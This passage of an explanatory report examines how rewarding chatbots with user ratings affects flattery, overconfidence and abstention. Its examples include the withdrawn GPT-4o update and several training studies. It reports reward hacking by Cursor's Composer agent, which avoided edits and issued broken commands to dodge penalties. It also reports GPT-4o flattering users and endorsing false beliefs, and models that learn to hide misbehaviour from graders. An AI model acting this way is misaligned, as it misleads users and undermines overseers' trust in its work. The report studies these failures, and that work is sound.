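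This is the threshold rule from the theory section with t = 0.25, except that it rewards acceptance instead of correctness. The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance that it will be accepted is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so they would have rejected nearly all the suggestions it no longer made. User feedback can evidently teach a model when not to make a suggestion.

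Chat ratings lack two things that made this possible. First, Cursor learns whether the user accepts each suggestion it shows, and it scores a rejected suggestion lower than no suggestion. In Meta's heart data, a false answer and an abstention would usually both get a 0. Second, a programmer loses almost nothing when Cursor makes no suggestion, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer.

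Cursor's coding agent, Composer, had the opposite problem from Meta's thumbs models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. But part of the reward depended on the edits themselves, and the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate began to fall sharply. The team changed the reward to stop this.

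In an earlier version of the training, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent then began issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Both tricks suggest that the model could tell, to some useful degree, how likely it was to succeed, which a chatbot would also need to do in order to hedge well. The agent asked too few or too many questions depending on how the reward scored asking.

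Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice when something is wrong. This argument is more convincing for code, where users usually notice errors, than for facts they may not check, such as the date a railway opened.

Cursor caught the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Meta's teams tracked farewells, follow-up questions, emojis, lists, length and false refusals. They didn't report counts of hedges or abstentions, so either could have become rarer without anyone noticing.

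## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Meta's papers describe controlled tests, whereas OpenAI released its model to ChatGPT's general users in April 2025. The model was trained partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The case covers the full path from ratings to a chatbot's answers, but the fault was sycophancy, and neither of OpenAI's two explanations includes a measurement of sycophancy or calibration.

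### Release and withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| April 25 | it completes the release |
| April 27 | it sees that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes the system prompt |
| April 28 | it starts to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
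| April 29 | it publishes a first explanation |
| May 2 | it publishes a longer one |

A system prompt is the instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's in hours, but system prompts affect answers less than post-training does, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model.

OpenAI acknowledged on May 2 that the withdrawn model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

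### What went into the update

OpenAI often tests many small changes to post-training separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory and changes to the use of user feedback, among other things. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The memory feature had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

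Changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.10 lower than plain ones, and three new signals each score flattering answers 0.04 higher. The starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, and the KL penalty is b = 0.05, as before.

| New signals | Net reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
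|---|---|---|
| none | −0.10 | 3% |
| one | −0.06 | 7% |
| two | −0.02 | 14% |
| three | +0.02 | 27% |

With any one signal, flattery still ends up much rarer than in the starting model, so a team that tested each signal alone could easily miss the problem. The real mechanism may have been different, because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights and the thumbs reward is the only new reward signal it named.

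### How it passed review

OpenAI tested the model in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. But some experts who tried the model by hand reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while.

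OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. An update that made ChatGPT more overconfident could therefore have passed the same review, even if those tests had detected the change.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the update was chosen. Engineers made many versions, then gave some users the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Those users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language.

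The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal results.

The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the experts, and OpenAI also concluded that it should have paid the experts more attention. The experts were right in this case, but one success doesn't show how often vague objections are correct.

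### The same bias in training and testing

OpenAI used approval from users both as a reward in training and as evidence for releasing the update. Its A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage. If users' preference for flattery had shaped the model in training, the same preference would also improve its test results.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of plain answers and 6% of flattering ones. An update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40% and changes nothing else. The thumbs-up rate rises from 5.1% to 5.4%. With a million independent chances for users to rate each version, that difference is more than nine times its standard error, so the update would look like a clear improvement. A larger test would strengthen this mistaken conclusion. Meta's failed version 12 had a more independent test, since it was trained on annotators' preferences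 and tested on users' behavior.

Although the A/B testers liked HH, complaints began almost at once. The loudest critics may have been a minority whose views had little effect on the average. Repetition could also explain the complaints, because a user may enjoy one compliment but be tired of them by the fiftieth, and a thumbs rating records a reaction to a single answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

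Tracking users' long-term satisfaction is a better remedy for flattery than for overconfidence. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The flattery was obvious, so people complained and OpenAI acted. Few people would notice if ChatGPT stopped writing "probably" before dates it got wrong, so users' long-term satisfaction might not fall.

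### How much to blame the ratings

OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part" and published no ablation, an experiment that removes changes to measure the effect of each. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions of the model. OpenAI may already have some of these results, because its engineers had made many versions with slightly different recipes.

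The two posts also describe the role of ratings differently. On April 29, OpenAI presented thumbs ratings as an established way of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec, its published guidelines for their behavior. On May 2, it said this update had introduced a reward based on thumbs ratings. The posts are compatible if earlier training used ratings in another way, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning, or if the new reward was added to an older one. In either case, the presence of ratings in training can't by itself explain why this update was worse than earlier ones, though their weight or the way OpenAI used them could.

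Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding is firmer than OpenAI's suspicion and supports it, but the article doesn't describe the evidence or show how large the effect was.

Some of GPT-4o's sycophancy came before the reward that OpenAI added in April. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was known internally as GG. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. OpenAI went back to GG partly to keep its gains in math, science and coding. Laboratory experiments have also found that sycophancy can arise at several stages of training.

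The thumbs reward is still a plausible contributor. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that confirmed questionable beliefs, and Meta's heart reward changed its chatbot's tone in a controlled test. But OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to estimate how much the thumbs reward contributed.

### From flattery to overconfidence

Many of the complaints were about praise, but ChatGPT also validated some users' factual claims. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. That answer was sycophantic and extremely overconfident, and rewarding a model for agreement encourages more answers like it when users express false beliefs.

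However, HH was in general use for only three or four days. The harmful conversations that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe took place over the spring and summer, and OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from users in March. These conversations are therefore evidence about GPT-4o over several months and can't be attributed to the April update.

The case provides even less evidence about neutral questions, such as when a railway opened. Neither post reports a comparison of HH's and GG's wrong answers, abstentions and stated confidence on the same factual questions.

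In a passage about deception, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card explains that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. The passage is about reinforcement learning in general, but a user who can't check an answer is also a fallible grader, so the argument should also apply to thumbs ratings. The card reports no experiment on them.

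### GPT-5's sycophancy scores

In the May 2 post, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its review and to let volunteers test some models before release.

The report on GPT-5 that August included sycophancy scores. OpenAI had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The table compares the latest version of GPT-4o with its successor, gpt-5-main. The last three rows come from SimpleQA without web access, and the abstention figures are what remains after subtracting the shares of right and wrong answers.

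| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Right | 44% | 46% |
| Wrong | 52% | 47% |
| Abstained | 4% | 7% |

In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These results don't measure how sycophantic HH, the withdrawn update, was, because the baseline was a later version of GPT-4o.

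The scores may also overstate the change. OpenAI trained against one sycophancy score, and the card doesn't specify whether a different grader produced the published results. If the same grader did both, the model could have learned to avoid what that grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that training against a particular misbehavior may lead models to hide it better in the long term, although making obnoxious flattery subtler is still a large improvement in the short term.

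The SimpleQA results are consistent with the idea that a model under less pressure to please says "I don't know" more often. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less, and the models differ in many other ways. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web browsing available, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. Without browsing, gpt-5-main still answered 93% of the SimpleQA questions and got about half of those wrong. The card includes no measure of how confident the model's answers were.

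OpenAI also continued to train on signals from users. GPT-5 has a router that chooses whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on when users switch models, how often they prefer the responses, and measured correctness. The router could learn to choose the model whose style users like better, but it can't remove a hedge from an answer because it doesn't write the answers.

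### Demand for GPT-4o's return

GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Some people found it stiff and robotic and missed GPT-4o's more personable style, according to Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations. Others felt they had lost a friend. In his *Shortform*, Adam Newgas blames much of the trouble on a botched launch and tighter usage limits, but he also thinks OpenAI got many complaints because it had reduced sycophancy. The complaints are therefore only partly evidence of what people want from an answer.

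In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which had a more casual tone. VICE's reviewer initially didn't find it sycophantic.

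A company that removes thumbs ratings from the reward can still come under pressure to please users, because it tracks how many of them return. But an answer can be friendly without overstating confidence, as in "Good question! I think it was 1871, but I'm not certain." The GPT-4o protests don't show whether people would use the product more if it gave that answer or an equally friendly one without the hedge.

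### OpenAI's checks in 2026

OpenAI's later safety reports make it hard to follow the trend in sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduced a test of emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover the new default models of May and August, also report this measure but include no sycophancy score among their safety evaluations. Emotional reliance is a poor substitute, since a chatbot can discourage dependence and still confirm a date the user got wrong. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the results. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, still cited the GPT-5 figures from August 2025.

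Both 2026 reports cover hallucination, and one of their tests uses conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. A model with web access checks the new model's answers for errors. These tests use the feedback only to find failures.

The larger of the two August models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the flagged conversations. The reduction was similar on other fact-heavy prompts and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. The result on flagged conversations may exaggerate the gain, since OpenAI selected cases where earlier models had failed, and a new model might do better on those without being more accurate overall. But the similar result on the other prompts suggests that selection doesn't explain all of the gain. The tests count errors without recording whether the model hedged them, so they can't show a change in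 calibration.

The August launch also involved conflicting offline and live test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's messages complied with policy, compared with 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in online tests, so it released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than worrying results from another test, but this time the live tests measured undesirable answers rather than user satisfaction.

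In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described new alignment evaluations that can block even broad internal use of a model. The card's safety overview focuses on whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope, and gives no figure for sycophancy. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats to harmless requests. Removing needless warnings is an improvement, but a company should check that it hasn't also removed justified hedges.

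OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but the rule had little effect without a test to enforce it.

### Other regressions and outside tests

According to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in March 2026 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". A reward for longer conversations could produce such phrases, but the phrases alone don't show that such a reward caused them. No one measured accuracy or confidence in this episode either.

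Users report that recent versions of ChatGPT are less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but they disagree about whether the problem has gone, as TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found in September 2026. For a UNESCO and University College London report from November, researchers ran a test closer to calibration, challenging 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) says that all 15 changed a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. This is underconfidence, whereas a preference for confident answers would produce overconfidence. Illingworth points out that the report names only two of the models and gives no separate results for any, so it can't show whether one company's training worked better than another's.

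*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models, including ChatGPT-5.3, in their chat apps and through their APIs, the interfaces for software developers. The researchers used the same prompts about personal conflicts in both, telling some of the conflicts first from one side and then from the other. Sycophancy differed between the apps and the APIs, so outside researchers who test a model only through its API may not be measuring the answers that ChatGPT's users see and rate.

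## Attempts to make training reward honest uncertainty

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI trained its models against flattery and added pre-launch tests. Neither step rewards a chatbot for admitting doubt. Several research teams have tried to encourage such admissions by changing the reward, the prompt or what happens to a finished answer. Their experiments test only how the reward affects the chatbot's answers, and almost all of them use questions with an answer key instead of ratings from users of chat products.

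### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the small open model Qwen2.5-7B write an answer and a confidence, then rewarded both. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

One such reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This is the highest expected reward possible for that answer, and it rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

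Some other proper scoring rules could reward the model more for deliberate nonsense than for an honest answer. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, for example, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence would earn 0.

The team trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The last two columns average results on six other sets of questions.

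| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on almost every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated that error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with a right answer receiving higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with at most 56% in Leng's direct-answer tests. On the other questions, however, the calibration error was still 21 points.

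### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward r for "I don't know". If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. This is the threshold rule on another scale. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

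| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | n/a | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining (r) was higher. At r = −0.5, even a random guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and the model never abstained. Only the highest reward clearly improved on the untrained model, and it eliminated about one right answer for every wrong answer it prevented. The test set had only around 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about five points. The team didn't measure calibration.

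A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at r = 0.3. That was the best policy if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because its accuracy averaged only 47% and answering scored higher than abstaining only above 65%. At the same reward, 82% of Qwen's answers were right, up from 67.5% when it had to answer every question, so it could evidently distinguish them to some extent.

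On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems but got only 35% right. Without that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had produced 66% right answers and no abstentions.

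### Following a requested threshold

A more flexible chatbot would accept a threshold from the user, such as "answer only if you are 85% sure". Terven and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-14B to do this, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested them at 0.65 and 0.85. The reward used the requested threshold for three versions and always used 0.75 for the fourth. Comparisons between the versions were inconclusive, so the study doesn't show that rewarding the requested threshold teaches a model to follow it.

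The training method samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one earns −0.65. At 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The gap between right and wrong answers is 1 in both cases, so changing the threshold has no direct effect on the update unless at least one sampled response abstains.

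Moon instead fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when an estimate of its accuracy exceeded a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. At an untrained threshold of 0.3, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). Training on four thresholds fixed this. In both versions, however, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75 made the model answer at least 93% of questions, up from 1% in the first version. Abstention that disappears when a user asks for a short reply would be of little use in a chat product.

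### Checking finished answers

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the chat model unchanged and trained a second component to estimate how likely each finished answer was to be right. The system showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. They scored every method with the threshold rule, under which always abstaining earns 0. The score columns average the scores at the two test thresholds.

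| Method | Trivia questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score, trivia | Score, second question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| original model's self-assessment, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.04 | −0.01 |

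The checker answered more trivia questions than the calibrated self-assessment and made fewer errors. Its probability estimates were also better, with a Brier score of 0.154 compared with 0.189. On NQ-Open, the second question set, it still did slightly worse than a system that never answered. Automatic grading overcounted errors, since a human reviewer accepted 40 of 150 responses that the software had marked wrong. The checker still led on trivia after those corrections.

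A check at this stage helps companies that train on ratings, because later training on those ratings can't teach the chat model to bypass it directly. The company would still have to recalibrate the checker whenever the chat model changed. Moon found that in four open model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 points between fine-tuning and preference training, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, removed nearly all the difference in calibration between the two stages. But it corrects only the model's internal probabilities, so users would still read the same confident wording.

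### Matching the words to the model's own uncertainty

Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for stating the confidence it seemed to have. They sampled several responses to the same question and treated agreement among them as the model's internal confidence. If six of ten responses gave 1871 as the opening date, a faithful response would give that date with about 60% confidence. The model also predicted how faithful its own confidence scores were, and training gave extra weight to faithful responses for which that prediction was accurate.

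After training on 2,000 questions about obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B improved in faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83 (on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions). Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, probably helped by a separate reward for correctness. A second language model then turned the percentages into hedges such as "probably", with almost no loss of faithfulness. A company could adjust that wording for different users without retraining the model.

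Faithful confidence can still be wrong. A model that answers 1871 ten times out of ten would be perfectly faithful if it claimed certainty, even if the line opened in 1874. For Llama, the extra weighting improved faithfulness but worsened the Brier score for internal confidence from 0.20 to 0.26.

The annotators who found these hedges more natural and helpful than an earlier method's also preferred them for their variety (98% of the time) and their fit with the context (96%).

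### Instructions without retraining

Prompts can produce some of the same caution with very little effort. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to state their confidence, announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They tested this on PopQA, a question set that includes many questions about obscure facts.

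| Model | Wrong answers, plain prompt | Wrong answers, full prompt | Questions answered, full prompt | Calibration error, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 36% | 56% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 32% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 52% | 45% | 0.50 |

The wrong-answer rates and calibration errors cover only questions that the models answered. With the plain prompt, all three models answered at least 96% of questions. The team later made the models guess on the questions they had declined, to check whether they had abstained on the right ones. GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A simpler method asked for a confidence score and withheld the least confident answers. It did slightly better on GPT-5 mini at the same coverage, with 32% of answers wrong. The prompt also left calibration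 poor, especially for Llama.

The models didn't respond to the payoffs as a rational decision-maker would. Under the original payoffs, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 70%. A penalty of 100 per error raises that cutoff to 99.4%. Yet in a test with GPT-5 mini, the larger penalty left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut it to 28.5%. Moon's models likewise abstained more when offered the option but barely responded to the threshold. A company that measured only the abstention rate could conclude that its instructions worked even though the model had ignored the penalty for errors.

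### Correcting ratings before training

Most of these rewards require known correct answers, which thumbs ratings don't provide. A company could have people, or a model with web access, check rated answers before training on them.

The effect then depends on whether the company deletes the wrong answers or relabels them as failures. Suppose a chatbot always answers a certain kind of history question without hedging, is right 60% of the time and always gets a thumbs-up. If the company deletes the wrong answers, only correct, unhedged ones remain, so training still rewards unhedged wording on every question of this kind. If it relabels them as failures, an unhedged answer earns +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%, an average of 0.2. "I don't know" also earns 0.2 in the theory's main example, so abstaining would now earn more than bluffing on any harder question.

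The checks would also have to include unrated answers, because a reward model like Meta's would otherwise still count a correct hedged answer as a 0 if nobody rated it. With verified labels, Leng's corrections could tie high confidence to accuracy instead of approval. Using ratings only to rank candidate answers, as Meta did for its character chatbots, limits the harm from a misleading thumbs-up but adds no information about accuracy.

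### Ratings after the outcome is known

Companies can also ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another learned from hindsight ratings, given after the customer found out whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

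In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. The team then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
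| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. In the approval model, hindsight raises d, the share of errors that users notice before they rate. When d is 40%, abstaining never gets more approval on average than answering, but if d rose to 80%, abstaining would get more whenever the chance of being right was below 50%.

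Liang and colleagues measured benefit and truthfulness, but not stated confidence. Their simulation also had a table of the products' true features. The simulated outcomes can be imperfect because the assistant's claims can't influence them, but they must contain some information about the truth. Nothing comparable exists for most chat questions, and a user who gets a wrong railway date but never relies on it may never learn of the error. Delayed ratings suit purchases, repairs and code much better. Cursor already uses something somewhat like a hindsight rating when it rewards edits that stay in a programmer's code.

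### User reports as leads to errors

According to the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI collected real answers that users had flagged as not factual, reviewed them and, where possible, created a factual reference set for judging new answers. It also trained GPT-4 on data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to reduce hallucinations. At launch, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world.

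User feedback can help improve accuracy, as it did when OpenAI used it to find errors and measure progress in reducing them. GPT-4's gain in accuracy can't be credited to that feedback alone, because the model was also more capable in other ways. Its calibration got worse during post-training, so reducing factual errors doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence.

OpenAI still tests models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors. In May 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on these conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal, financial and similar prompts. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, but repeated the specific error a user had reported significantly less often. A new model may avoid the old mistake and make a different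 one, so the overall error count is the better measure of accuracy.

User reports cover only the errors that people notice, so the test set omits false dates that everyone believes and correct answers that should have been hedged.

### From short questions to ordinary requests

Most of these fixes have been shown to work only on short questions with known answers, such as trivia and exam questions. Chat ratings also cover longer replies. A plan for a week's holiday might contain thirty claims about trains, prices and opening hours but receive a single thumbs-up. There is no single outcome to compare with a stated confidence, and "I don't know" would be a poor reply to the whole request. The chatbot would have to express uncertainty about particular claims, and the reward would have to identify those claims.

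Some methods worked less well on new questions, even when those were also short and factual. The calibration error of Damani's method rose from 3 points to 21 on other question sets. Moon used a model's estimate of its own accuracy to decide when to show an answer. With the estimate calibrated on trivia and a threshold of 0.75, the system did worse on more obscure facts than one that never answered. Open-ended requests differ from the training questions much more than these test sets did.

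Liu's method is easier to extend because it scores each sentence separately and measures faithfulness without an answer key. However, the full reward did use correct answers. An open-ended request also has many good replies, so disagreement between samples may reflect variety rather than doubt.

OpenAI has a related measure for realistic conversations. It generates a new model's replies to past ChatGPT conversations, and another model checks the replies and the reasoning behind them for several kinds of misbehavior, including concealed uncertainty. OpenAI predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. A measure like this could still show whether adding thumbs ratings to the reward makes a chatbot conceal more uncertainty.

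### Which fixes users would still like

Hindsight training has the best evidence of keeping users happy. Immediate ratings of the two shopping assistants differed by only 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14. Correcting errors that users report should also be popular, since it can change the facts in an answer without changing the tone.

Hedges are a greater risk, but their number and wording matter. A chatbot that hedged only when its chance of being right was below 70% could give most of its good answers without a hedge. Kim's and Liu's experiments suggest that impersonal or varied wording would help, but neither tested whether a well-placed hedge would earn as many thumbs-up ratings as a plain answer. Damani's team didn't test how users reacted to its stated percentages, so their effect on ratings is also uncertain.

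Frequent abstention would probably fare worst in user ratings. Terven's checker left 69% of trivia questions unanswered, and Qwen3-4B declined 41% of exam questions at the setting that prevented the most errors. People who vote against refusals are unlikely to reward abstaining this often, even if it spares them many mistakes. A product could use the same checker to add a warning to a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. Users would see more wrong answers, but they would also have an answer they could check.
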